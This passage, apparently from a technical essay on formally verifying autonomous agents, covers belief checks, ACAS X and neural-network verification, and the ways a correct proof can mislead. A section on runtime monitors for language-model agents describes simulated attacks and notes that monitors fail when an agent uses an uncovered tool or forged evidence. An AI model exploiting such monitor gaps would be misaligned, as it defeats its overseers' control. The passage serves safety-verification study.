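Norms raise the same difficulty. By Sifakis's formula, an agent with no stored traffic rules can run every red light without acting irresponsibly, because it never knows that it is doing anything wrong. A manufacturer could use this as an excuse. But Sifakis notes that developers choose a machine's norms, and he treats a failure to follow them as a breach of safety. An assessor should therefore require both that the car stops at red lights and that the relevant rule is among its norms.

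### Beliefs that are only labels

An engineer could replace the word "safe" with "p17" throughout an agent's program and the property, and AJPF would return the same result. The word helps human readers, but it could also mislead them. Suppose that a neural network makes all of a car's decisions and a small program stores the belief "safe" just before each acceleration. The car then satisfies

G (accelerates → B safe)

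in every run, although the belief has no influence on what it does.

The best reply is to check what causes the belief and what the belief affects. If the agent should believe "safe" only when it has received that percept, engineers can state this as a property and check it. To test whether the belief affects the decision, they can compare two copies of the program that differ only in that belief, as in the check for daylight. If the copies always make the same decision, the belief is only a label. In a Gwendolen program, a reader can often see this from the code, because a belief that appears in no trigger, guard, goal or inference rule cannot affect which plan the agent selects.

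*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* proposes a way to question the agent itself about its decisions. If a nuclear inspector asked why a rover couldn't go to a particular waypoint, the rover's decision procedure would try the instruction without moving the rover. The rover would then report what blocked it, perhaps that the waypoint is too close to a drum of waste. This explanation would come from the same beliefs and plans that stop the rover in operation. The architecture is still only a design.

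Even a belief that passes all these checks may not amount to understanding. Sifakis supports his distinction with John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who understands no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Sifakis takes it to show that behavioural tests can't distinguish real understanding from a simulation. But since the person is following written rules, Searle's argument would apply just as much to a program whose beliefs anyone can read. An assessor doesn't need to settle this, because knowing when a car stores "safe" and what it does as a result is enough to predict whether it will accelerate.

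### Risks that a yes/no belief leaves out

AJPF treats a belief as something the agent either has or lacks, but safety usually depends on how likely things are. In their article on two-stage verification, Dennis and colleagues give the example of an unmanned aircraft whose radar detects only 90% of approaching collisions. The agent has a plan to evade whenever it believes that a collision is coming. AJPF proved that it always follows this plan:

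B collision → F evade

The team added the radar's reliability to the verification environment to find out how often the aircraft evades a real danger. AJPF recorded the probabilities of the radar detecting and missing the other aircraft, then passed its graph of states to the probabilistic model checker PRISM. PRISM calculated that the aircraft would take evasive action with a probability of 0.9. The agent's decisions are correct, but the aircraft fails to evade one danger in ten because the radar misses the other aircraft.

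PRISM returned the same 0.9 for a larger program with 22 plans, which also covered taxiing, take-off and air traffic control. The researchers had put that number in, so the examples mainly confirm that the translation works. The method should be more informative when several uncertainties combine. One of the team's intended uses is a robot that hands a table leg to a person and has to judge from the person's gaze and hand position whether they are ready to take it.

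A yes/no belief can also hide large differences between options. Suppose an agent classes any route with less than a 1% risk of collision as safe. If one route has a risk of 0.9% and another 0.001%, the agent can take the riskier one and still pass verification. And if an aircraft's engine fails, every option may be above the threshold, and a ban on unsafe choices would then rule out all of them.

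Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledged this in 2013 and made probability their main subject for future work. They wanted to verify that an agent never chooses an action it believes is more likely to lead to a bad situation than its other options, and to account for how serious each bad situation would be. By itself, the rule about likelihood would keep aircraft on the ground, since not flying is usually the safest option. Engineers would also have to specify how much risk a mission is worth.

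The need for probabilities is more obvious with agents built on language models, because the same input can produce different actions. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a model checker might represent the state of such an agent as its task, memory and past tool use. A probabilistic checker could then calculate how likely the agent is to reach an unsafe state, such as one in which it has exposed personal data.

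Another approach is to calculate the chance that a whole mission succeeds, as Hoffmann, Ireland and colleagues (2016) did in *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* for a drone that searches an arena for objects and carries them to a deposit site. They used small simulations to estimate things like how long individual actions take, then combined these estimates in a PRISM model. With three objects and a limit of 900 seconds, the model had about 116 million states. PRISM took between 5 and 14 minutes to check each property, whereas 10,000 simulated missions would have taken over two weeks.

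The drone completed its mission with a probability between 0.68 and 0.76. This is a range because the team had to round the times to whole numbers. The most common failure was searching the whole arena and still missing an object, with a probability between 0.18 and 0.26. The probability of an emergency landing was about 0.06.

Hoffmann and colleagues contrast their method with that of Dennis and her co-authors, who verify the decision procedure in isolation. For an operator deciding whether to send the drone, a success rate is more useful than a proof that the drone tries to succeed. But the rate is only as accurate as the hand-built model and its estimates, and it doesn't explain any particular failure. The drone chooses the action with the largest numerical weight, so an investigator who wanted to know what it believed would find little more than its position, battery level and current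 mode.

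## Optimised tables and neural networks, which contain no written rules

Programmers wrote the plans for the cruise control, the satellites and the search robot, so a verifier could refer to these systems' beliefs and goals by name. Optimisation or training produces other decision procedures, which consist only of numbers. Verifiers can still prove a lot about what systems using these procedures decide, but finding out why they decide it is much harder.

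### A table that an optimiser filled in

The US Federal Aviation Administration led the development of ACAS X, a system that advises pilots to climb, descend or hold their height when another aircraft comes too close. The designers of its predecessor, TCAS, worked out the advice from the geometry of flight paths. The designers of ACAS X estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn. A computer then searched for the advice that makes a near-collision least likely while disturbing pilots as little as possible. The result is a huge table of scores. In flight, the software looks up the current situation in the table and issues one of 16 advisories, such as "do not climb", or none.

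In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked this table during the system's development. They looked for situations where the table gives unsafe advice although safe advice exists. They could not prove that it always prevents near-collisions, because two aircraft may already be too close for any advice to help.

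They first worked out a safe region for each advisory, the set of relative positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the other aircraft. They assumed that neither aircraft turns, that the other keeps a constant speed and direction, and that the pilot complies within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration. They then proved the regions correct with KeYmaera, the theorem prover also used for the cruise control's distance rule.

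The team wrote each region in two ways. One formula refers to every future moment of the encounter, which makes it easier to prove safe. The other needs only arithmetic on the current positions and speeds, which makes it quick to evaluate. The team proved that the two are equivalent. (They have since become a test case for methods that carry a proof from one version of a model to another, as in *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026).)

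Finally, the team compared the table's advice with the safe regions at every point of the table's grid. The grid has 187 directions and 37 speeds of relative horizontal motion, 101 horizontal distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 height differences and 33 states of the current advisory:

187 × 37 × 101 × 25 × 25 × 45 × 33 = 648,591,384,375

The researchers did not have to simulate what happens after each of these points, because the proof about the safe regions already covers it.

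| | Pilot reacts after 3 seconds | Pilot reacts at once |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is safe, or no advice would be | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) |
| Advice is not proved safe, but other advice would be | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |

The 97.7% is not a safety rating, because it includes hopeless situations and counts each grid point once, however rarely aircraft get into the situation that point represents.

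In one of the counterexamples, the other aircraft is 4,000 feet away horizontally and 1,200 feet higher, and the horizontal distance is closing at 180 feet per second. The pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the other aircraft is descending at the same rate. If both carried on, they would reach the same height after 12 seconds and pass 10 seconds later, about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advice is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys levels off 156 feet above the starting height. When the aircraft meet, the other has descended to 89 feet above that starting height, so they pass only 67 feet apart.

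People then inspected the table and traced much of the problem to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began improving. The comparison had shown them where to look but could not explain the problem, and the table itself shows only that "do not climb" had the best score.

### How far the comparison reaches

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples are probably false alarms. In the model, the pilot follows an advisory forever, but ACAS X can change its advice a second later, and the team found that it often would. The team later extended the proofs to advice that is not safe by itself but can still be made safe by a later advisory, according to its project page, *Case Study*. Another follow-up, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), drops the assumption that the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity.

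The comparison can also miss faults, because aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point. Between points, ACAS X blends the scores of the surrounding points. Suppose that it issues the advisory with the lowest score, and that advisories A, B and C score 0, 10 and 4 at one point and 10, 0 and 4 at the next. The system issues A at the first point and B at the second. Halfway between them, the blended scores are 5, 5 and 4, so it issues C. C might be unsafe there, and a check of the grid points would not reveal it.

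Even 649 billion points are only a sample of the situations the system can meet. Jeannin and colleagues note that checking a grid cell's corners is enough when all the corners have the same advisory. For other cells, they proposed proving that no unsafe advisory can be selected anywhere inside the cell. Neural networks have no grid, so they need this kind of proof everywhere.

### Bounding and splitting a neural network

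ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes.

A neural network passes numbers through layers of nodes. Each node in the ACAS Xu networks adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each network has 300 of these nodes, five inputs that describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advisories.

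The method for proving things about such networks is easier to see with only two nodes. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1, that the output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

and that an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 0.6.

The simplest approach is to work out a range for each node. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so the difference lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method treats the two nodes as if they could vary separately, although both depend on the same x.

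The verifier can then split the problem at x = 0.5, where the second node switches on. Below that point, the second node gives 0, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. Above it, both nodes are on, so y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The true range is therefore 0 to 0.5, and the claim holds for all the infinitely many values of x.

The split works because each half of the problem is linear, so the verifier can cancel the two x's. If it kept using separate ranges, it would still get 0 to 1 for the upper half.

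Modern tools often avoid a split by bounding each node with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between the lines x − 0.5 and 0.5x. Since y = x − ReLU(x − 0.5), y lies between 0.5x and 0.5, which again gives a range of 0 to 0.5. Using 0 as the lower bound on ReLU(x − 0.5) would also be valid, but the tool would then get an upper limit of 1 for y and would have to split.

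If each of n nodes can be on or off, there may be 2ⁿ cases, which is too many to check when n is 300. The tools therefore depend on good bounds to determine whether most nodes are on or off without checking both cases.

### ACAS Xu in 2017

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) were the first to prove substantial properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Their tool postpones each split for as long as it can. Splitting on about 10% of the nodes was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest. General-purpose solvers did much worse. On eight simple problems with a four-hour limit each, Z3, which had handled the drone's flying rules so quickly, solved none, while Reluplex solved each in 2 to 93 seconds.

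The team then checked ten more realistic properties. They proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in the specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Another property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four. They also ran out of time on the claim that one network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are well separated in height.

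Two properties were false. One network was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or a continued gentle left turn when the aircraft were far apart in height, but Reluplex found an input for which it does neither. For 35 networks, "clear of conflict" could be the worst option even though the other aircraft was far away and slow. The team later judged this acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. So a counterexample may reveal a mistake in the specification rather than in the network.

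ACAS Xu's developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If every run had been clean, the 3/n bound would limit the failure rate to about two in a million encounters of the kind simulated. The Reluplex proofs cover every input in a region, however unlikely, but only for the properties that someone wrote down. The proofs are also slightly uncertain, because the tool rounds its calculations and the team could not guarantee that rounding never affects an answer.

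### The state of the art in 2026

Researchers now compare their tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, including the one about strong turns that Reluplex could not answer. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47.

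The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions, or 94%. It automatically searches for the lines that give the tightest bounds and splits the problem where those bounds are still too loose. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108 without a wrong verdict. Two researchers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the tasks.

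| Network | Parameters | Question | Proved | Counterexample found | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Is the advice right throughout a region? | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | Does it keep the drone stable? | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Do similar sentences get the same label? | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Do small pixel changes leave the label the same? | 18 | 0 | 18 |
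| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The same | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | The same | 0 | 36 | 45 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the bigger vision transformer, yet α,β-CROWN settled every question about it. Some of those questions let only a single pixel change. Transformers also use operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team set the transformer questions and left out those that a basic method could easily answer.

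A proof can cover less than the wording of a property suggests. The sentence classifiers are used for a chatbot-safety task, such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A large language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small network that takes this list as input. The check covers every point in a box around the numbers for some paraphrases, but it can't show that all paraphrases fall inside that box.

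The verifiers also make mistakes. Organisers penalised α,β-CROWN for one wrong answer and another tool, NeuralSAT, for 94. Such errors are easy to catch when another tool produces a counterexample to a claimed proof, but not when no tool finds one. The tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties of the vision transformers, far more than any competitor. The creators of that task warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools, because they had filtered out most cases with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so an assessor should not rely on its perfect score. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

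Verifying a network alone does not show that the aircraft it steers will avoid a collision, because each piece of advice changes the situation in which the network gives the next. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* combines a network check with safe regions like those of ACAS X to cover whole encounters. The researchers divided the possible situations into 23.2 million small cubes and found 185,000 in which the network's decision was critical. Z3 proved the network safe in only 21,400 (12%) of these, although it had just two hidden layers of 16 nodes. A cube without a proof isn't necessarily dangerous, but the method shows that the network avoids all collisions only if every critical cube is proved safe.

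### Complete coverage without reasons

Among other properties, Reluplex proved that an ACAS Xu network advises a strong right turn whenever another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. The proof took 58,914 splits. Together they show that no input in the region breaks the rule, but they don't reveal a belief that an aircraft is on the left or a goal of passing behind it.

A proof about a network shows what a system decides, and a proof that compares two copies of the network can also show what its decisions depend on. Since 2026 the competition's standard format has allowed a property to involve several networks, or the same network twice. One new task consisted of 50 questions about whether outputs of the ACAS Xu networks move steadily in one direction as an input changes. The answer was no every time, and four tools found all 50 counterexamples. An engineer would therefore need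 to check a rule of thumb such as "the closer the aircraft, the worse the score for carrying on" before trusting it as an explanation of the networks.

### Extracting a decision tree

If a network contains no readable rules, researchers can try to train a readable program to imitate it. A decision tree is a natural choice. It applies a series of yes/no tests to the inputs to select an action.

Suppose a vehicle using the two-node network turns when y is greater than 0.3. Since y equals x up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 after that, the vehicle turns exactly when x is greater than 0.3. A tree with one question can therefore replace the whole network. But if a programmer fitted the tree to samples and got a threshold of 0.31, the two would disagree for x between 0.3 and 0.31, and a proof about the tree would not apply to the network in that gap.

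Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) developed VIPER, a well-known version of this approach, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. The tree controls the system during training, and the network provides the action it would have taken in each situation the tree reaches. Training gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would do more harm. The researchers proved that a tree extracted for a simple game based on Pong never loses, and that another tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Both trees performed as well as the networks they came from.

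Replacing the network with such a tree is the safest option, because the proof then covers the program that runs. Engineers who want to keep the network have to prove that it agrees with the tree, which again requires verifying a network. Unless the two agree, an explanation taken from the tree is also only a guess about the network. Even if they do agree, the network may compute the same action in a different way.

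These trees worked because the inputs were already quantities such as the position of a ball or the angle of a pole. A tree would be unreadable if it branched on the brightness of individual pixels or had 50,000 decision points. A tree also doesn't include goals, so it can show that the cart moves left when the pole leans left, but someone has to add that this is meant to keep the pole up.

### Proofs that use a network's inner workings

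Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights and internal values to work out which algorithm it has learned. If they succeed, they can use the algorithm to shorten a proof. A verifier that treated the two-node network as "copy x, but stop at 0.5" would not need to try any splits.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest number from a short list. Such a network can solve the task by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. The weights can be used to prove that larger numbers attract more attention and that the copying works, without running the network on every list. The team wrote 102 proof strategies of this kind and applied them to 151 trained networks.

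They found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that a more accurate understanding gave better guarantees. A short proof therefore tests the researchers' account of how the network works, because a proof that relies on a mistaken account will fail or guarantee very little.

This comes closer to giving reasons than anything else here, because the proof follows the steps by which the network reaches its answer. However, it guarantees a minimum accuracy over all lists, not a correct answer for each. The team also found that small, unexplained irregularities in the weights add up from step to step and weaken the guarantee. Picking the largest number is much simpler than deciding when to merge into traffic, and a mechanism that copies a number is not yet a belief or a goal.

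### Whether networks can only be tested

Li, Sifakis and their co-authors concluded from their experiments on autopilots that testing is the only option for a complete driving system. In 2026, Sifakis described AI systems as opaque, empirical and unpredictable, and wrote that AI components cannot currently reach his target of around 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

Some neural networks can be formally verified as well as tested. Verifiers have settled every standard question about the ACAS Xu networks, in 139 cases with a proof that covers infinitely many inputs. These networks are just as opaque as others of their size, but researchers didn't need to understand them to prove things about them.

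Sifakis and his colleagues are still right about complete driving systems, though the main obstacle may be describing the inputs rather than the size of the networks. An engineer can describe "another aircraft directly ahead" with limits on five numbers, but nobody can write down limits on pixel values that include every picture of a pedestrian and no others. Most proofs about image networks therefore cover only small changes to particular pictures. One competition task tries to get around this by attaching the network to an image generator, so that the verifier can vary the distance to a car and four numbers that control the surroundings. The proof then covers every picture the generator can produce within those limits, but real cameras also produce pictures outside that set.

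Proofs also don't provide the failure rate that Sifakis asks for. A proof can show that a network never breaks a rule inside a region, which means the failure rate for that rule is zero there. An assessor would still have to test how often the system leaves the region and how it behaves outside it.

### Putting the decision in readable code

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by using learned components for perception and prediction and a readable program for the important decisions. Sifakis writes that designers are gradually moving in this direction, from the single camera-to-steering networks that car makers adopted early on to systems with separate modules for perception, reasoning and decisions.

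Two of the case studies that Farrell and colleagues collect show how this can work. An underwater vehicle that inspects pipes interprets its sonar with neural networks and manages its plans with a behaviour tree, a readable structure of conditions and actions. Its engineers verified the networks and parts of the complete system. DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments, applies rules written by clinicians to a patient's vital signs, symptoms and other details, then suggests diagnoses and tests. Its designers chose rules so that doctors, who make the final judgement, could examine how it reaches a suggestion.

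A readable program can also supervise a learned or optimised one. Jeannin and colleagues discussed three ways to add their safe regions to ACAS X:

- penalise unsafe advice during the optimisation that produces the table;
- check the table's final advice in flight and replace it if it is outside the safe region;
- add a penalty for unsafe advice to the scores that the system already adjusts in flight.

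They consider the in-flight check the cleanest option because the safety proof then applies directly whenever its assumptions hold, but the check needs an extra decision component. The engineers would have to choose the size of either penalty, and the optimiser or the other scores might still outweigh it.

Supervision reduces performance. The optimiser balanced safety against needless alarms, but the safe regions do not account for alarms. The in-flight check would overrule the table's advice at the 2.3% of grid points where it was not proved safe, even in the many cases where ACAS X would have corrected itself a moment later. Pilots who receive too many unnecessary instructions may start to ignore them.

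An investigator can learn more about the system's reasons when the readable part makes more of the decisions. If that part can only veto options, the investigator can learn from its records why it rejected an option, but not why the learned part proposed it. If the readable part chooses the action, its records can show the reasons for the choice, but someone has to write rules for every situation, including those in which a trained network would have done better.

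### Rules around language-model agents

Agents built on large language models are harder to verify because people use them for tasks that are difficult to cover with fixed rules, such as turning hurried messages into a plan, and because the models are far larger than the networks in the competition. An agent will usually give a reason for an action when asked, but the same network produces that answer, and it may not describe what led to the action.

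An agent built on a large language model affects the world by calling tools, for example to send a file or book a flight, and a separate program can check each call before it takes effect. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built such a monitor for simulated military and civil tasks. They argue that armed forces often buy a model from a company that updates it on its own schedule, so the buyer cannot retrain the model but can control its access to other systems.

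Their main example is an agent that arranges medical evacuations. It makes four calls:

1. It requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft.
2. It plans a route across the front line, which is lawful for a protected flight.
3. It changes the cargo list. The cargo field looks ordinary, but a free-text note mentions ammunition.
4. It sends the aircraft across the line.

Each call looks acceptable by itself, but together they put ammunition on an aircraft under medical protection, which misuses the marking. To stop the fourth call, a monitor needs the aircraft's location, a record of its marking, and a way to interpret the note.

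The team therefore uses three monitors, for location, timing and the meaning of text. The timing rules are formulas about past events. For example, the agent may launch a flight only if it has received clearance and launch authority within a set period. The location rules cover data as well as aircraft. The monitor flags a violation as soon as the agent opens a channel through which a patient's record could reach an unauthorised partner, before the record moves.

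The system tries each proposed call on a copy of its model of the world and carries it out only if the combined verdict of three monitors allows it, so it can prevent violations instead of only reporting them. Any one or two of the monitors let through a substantial share of simulated attacks. With all three and a cautious blocking policy, no attack succeeded and the team saw no false alarms. The team also tested a planner that did not know the rules. It reached a forbidden state in most missions without the monitors and in none with them. About four in five of the runs in which the monitors refused a call still ended acceptably.

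These results come from tests, so they cover only a sample of scenarios. Kekatos and colleagues also found that the protection fails if the agent has a tool that the monitors do not cover, or if someone can forge the evidence the monitors rely on. The text monitor is probably the weakest part, since it has to interpret language. It can report uncertainty, which at least prevents a guess from counting as a definite verdict.

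The rules about location and timing are precise enough for formal verification. An engineer could use a model checker to determine whether any sequence of tool calls that the monitors permit leads to a forbidden state. The checker would treat the language model as the environment and allow it to request any call at any time, just as AJPF allows any combination of percepts to arrive. The proof would then hold for any later model from the supplier, as long as it had the same tools and the text monitor classified the notes correctly.

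When the monitors block a call, they record the rule and the evidence, so an operator can see why the evacuation flight did not leave. They do not record why the agent put ammunition on the aircraft. It may have misread a message, followed an attacker's instructions or tried to save a flight. To look for the reason, an investigator would have to examine the messages the agent received and run further tests.

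## How a correct proof can still mislead

A proof about the evacuation monitors would hold only if the text monitor classified the notes correctly, and every other proof described so far depends on similar conditions. The requirement must be the right one, the model must allow for everything the surroundings can do, and the agent's beliefs must match the facts. The verifier and the unverified code around the program must also work. If any of these conditions fails, the system can do harm even though the proof contains no mistake.

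### A program, a model and the world

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar signals had bounced off the rising moon. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

In 1960, a US missile warning system mistook the rising moon for a Soviet attack. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) argues that a proof of the program's correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. Engineers design a program around a model of the world, which keeps some features and drops the rest. To prove the program correct, they write a specification in terms of the same model and show that any system that follows the program will satisfy it. If the model leaves out the moon, the program can satisfy the specification and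 still raise the alarm. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency".

Logicians have a precise theory of how a program relates to a model, but Smith saw no theory of how a model relates to the world. Many failures start with a mismatch between the model and the world. He once saw a tractor caught halfway across a junction because the traffic lights allowed only enough time for faster vehicles. A proof that the lights never show green in both directions would have been correct, but it would not have helped the tractor driver.

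Simulations have the same weakness, because programmers build them from models too. Only use in the real world tests whether the model fits.

Smith is right about what a proof covers, but engineers can still collect evidence about its assumptions without a general theory. They can measure how hard a car brakes or how quickly pilots react to an advisory. However, they can check only the assumptions they have thought of, and nobody at Thule had considered that the radar might detect the moon.

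### Specifications with gaps

A specification can leave out part of what its writer wanted. Smith's example is a program that must split a number C into two factors, A and B, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, the program answers 1 and 14, although the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer rules out 1, the program can still answer −1 and −14.

Gaps like this also occur in large verified programs. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found one in IronFleet, which keeps several servers in agreement so that a service keeps running if one crashes. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so such a program should carry out each request exactly once. IronFleet did so, but its specification did not require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program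 still passed verification.

IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and had not intended the guarantee to cover it. Smith had asked whose intention decides whether a program is correct, and here the two teams had different intentions. An assessor who reads only that a system is "verified" can't tell whose intention the proof was written to meet.

Engineers can look for such gaps by breaking a program on purpose and checking that the proof then fails. Fonseca and colleagues automated this with random changes. For three of IronFleet's functions, their tool found a change that disabled the feature and still passed verification, after an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for the third.

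egdaylight quotes Nancy Leveson, a specialist in system safety, as writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." If she is even roughly right, the choice of property deserves more of an assessor's time than the proof does.

### Empty proofs

The cruise-control agent has to satisfy

G (accelerates → B safe)

An agent that never accelerates satisfies any requirement of the form "if the agent accelerates, then X is true," because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A model checker would therefore pass both a working cruise control and one that never moves the car.

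Verifiers call this a vacuous pass. More precisely, a property passes vacuously if some part of it makes no difference, so that an engineer could replace that part with anything and the property would still hold. To check for this, the engineer replaces "B safe" with "false":

G (accelerates → false)

To check whether a proof about what an agent does when it accelerates is empty, an engineer can test a second property, that the agent never accelerates. If the second property also holds, the original proof was empty. If it fails, the counterexample is a run in which the agent accelerates, so the engineer can examine a case where the original property applies. *Sanity checks in formal verification* describes a way to automate the check for hardware, in which the solver chooses which part of the property to invert and looks for a choice that doesn't change the result.

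Vacuous passes are common in practice. In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure comes from one company's experience almost thirty years ago and may not apply to autonomous systems, but the problem persists. O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Formal verification's greatest bloopers* includes vacuity and misunderstood assumptions among the reasons "formally proven" hardware has turned out to contain errors.

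Fonseca and colleagues found a useless check in Chapar, a verified system for storing data on several servers. A test program was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see a post announcing a new photo could also see the photo. The programmer mistakenly had it confirm that the post was not blank. That check ran only if the post contained the word "Uploaded", so it could never fail.

A property can also pass a vacuity check and still be too weak. Suppose a programmer deletes the condition that stops the cruise control from accelerating while the driver brakes. On a clear road, the agent could then accelerate against the driver's wishes, but the property would still hold because the agent would believe that the distance was safe. Coverage checks look for this kind of gap by changing one part of the program at a time and reporting which properties fail. If none fails, the proofs do not depend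 on that part, and a property may be missing.

### An obstacle that moves out of the way

Assumptions about the surroundings can make a proof misleading even when it proves the right property. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a car that must stop before a stationary obstacle. Ordinary driving software requests an acceleration, and a safety controller either accepts the request or brakes as hard as possible. The team used KeYmaera X, the successor to the theorem prover that verified the cruise control's distance rule.

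The faulty controller accepts a request if the car cannot reach the obstacle before the next decision, even at full acceleration:

d ≥ vT + aT²/2

Here d is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed, T is the time between decisions, and a is the maximum acceleration. The controller does not check whether the car will still have room to stop afterwards.

Suppose the car is stationary, 1 metre from the obstacle, and its controller makes a decision once a second. The car can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and brake at up to 3. The driving software requests an acceleration of 1.8. The controller accepts because even full acceleration would move the car exactly 1 metre before the next decision. A second later, the car has moved 0.9 metres and is travelling at 1.8 metres per second. It needs 0.54 metres to stop, but the obstacle is only 0.1 metres away.

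A real car would crash, but KeYmaera X proved that the car in the model never passes the obstacle. The model repositions the obstacle before each decision, always far enough away for the car to stop. This assumption is reasonable because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car. But it also means that, after the controller's bad decision, the model has to move the obstacle at least 44 centimetres further away, which prevents the crash.

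The remedy is an extra check on the loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every decision and implies the requirement. KeYmaera X needs an invariant because it can't check an endless series of decisions one by one. The misleading proof used the invariant "the car has not passed the obstacle", which is still true 0.1 metres before the crash. Selvaraj and colleagues check that the model allows the obstacle to stay where it is whenever the invariant holds, and this invariant fails. The stronger invariant "the car can still stop in time" passes, but the faulty controller violates it with its first decision, so the safety proof fails.

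AJPF's verification environments mostly avoid this error because any percept can follow any other, whatever the agent does. Engineers reintroduce the risk when they add assumptions to make a proof succeed. Tools that automatically generate controllers have the same weakness. If a controller has to reach its goal only when its surroundings behave as assumed, it can meet the specification by causing them to violate those assumptions.

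### A safety controller with nothing to do

The team's other faulty proof uses the same safety controller but adds the assumption that, between decisions, the driving software never takes the car further than its current braking distance. The obstacle is always at least that far away, so the car can't reach it whatever the controller does, and the proof succeeds without testing the controller.

The assumption also prevents the car from ever moving, because the car starts at rest and a stationary car has a braking distance of zero. Like the parked cruise control, it is safe whether or not it makes good decisions.

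Confirming that the model has at least one safe run does not catch this problem, because the model does have one. Selvaraj and colleagues instead delete the safety controller from the model and try the proof again. If it still succeeds, the original proof established nothing about the controller. They also give a condition that rules out the problem: in at least one situation, the car would break the invariant if the controller did not step in.

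The corrected controller leaves room to stop after accelerating, with b for the braking rate:

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

In the example, it would need 1.67 metres before it accepted the request, so it brakes. The table compares the three models.

| Model | Proof that the car never passes the obstacle | The same proof with the extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| The obstacle moves out of the way | Succeeds | Fails |
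| The safety controller has nothing to do | Succeeds | Fails |
| Corrected controller | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Without the extra checks, an assessor would have seen three successful proofs and no sign that two of the controllers were faulty. But the checks catch only these two kinds of error. For example, if ice cut the car's braking from 3 metres per second squared to 1, stopping from 2 metres per second would take 2 metres instead of 0.67, and even the corrected controller could hit the obstacle.

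### From sensors to beliefs

A proof about beliefs cannot show that the beliefs are true. If a rational agent had run the station at Thule, AJPF could have proved that the agent raises the alarm only when it believes missiles are coming. The moon would have led the agent to believe this, and it would have raised a false alarm without violating the proved property.

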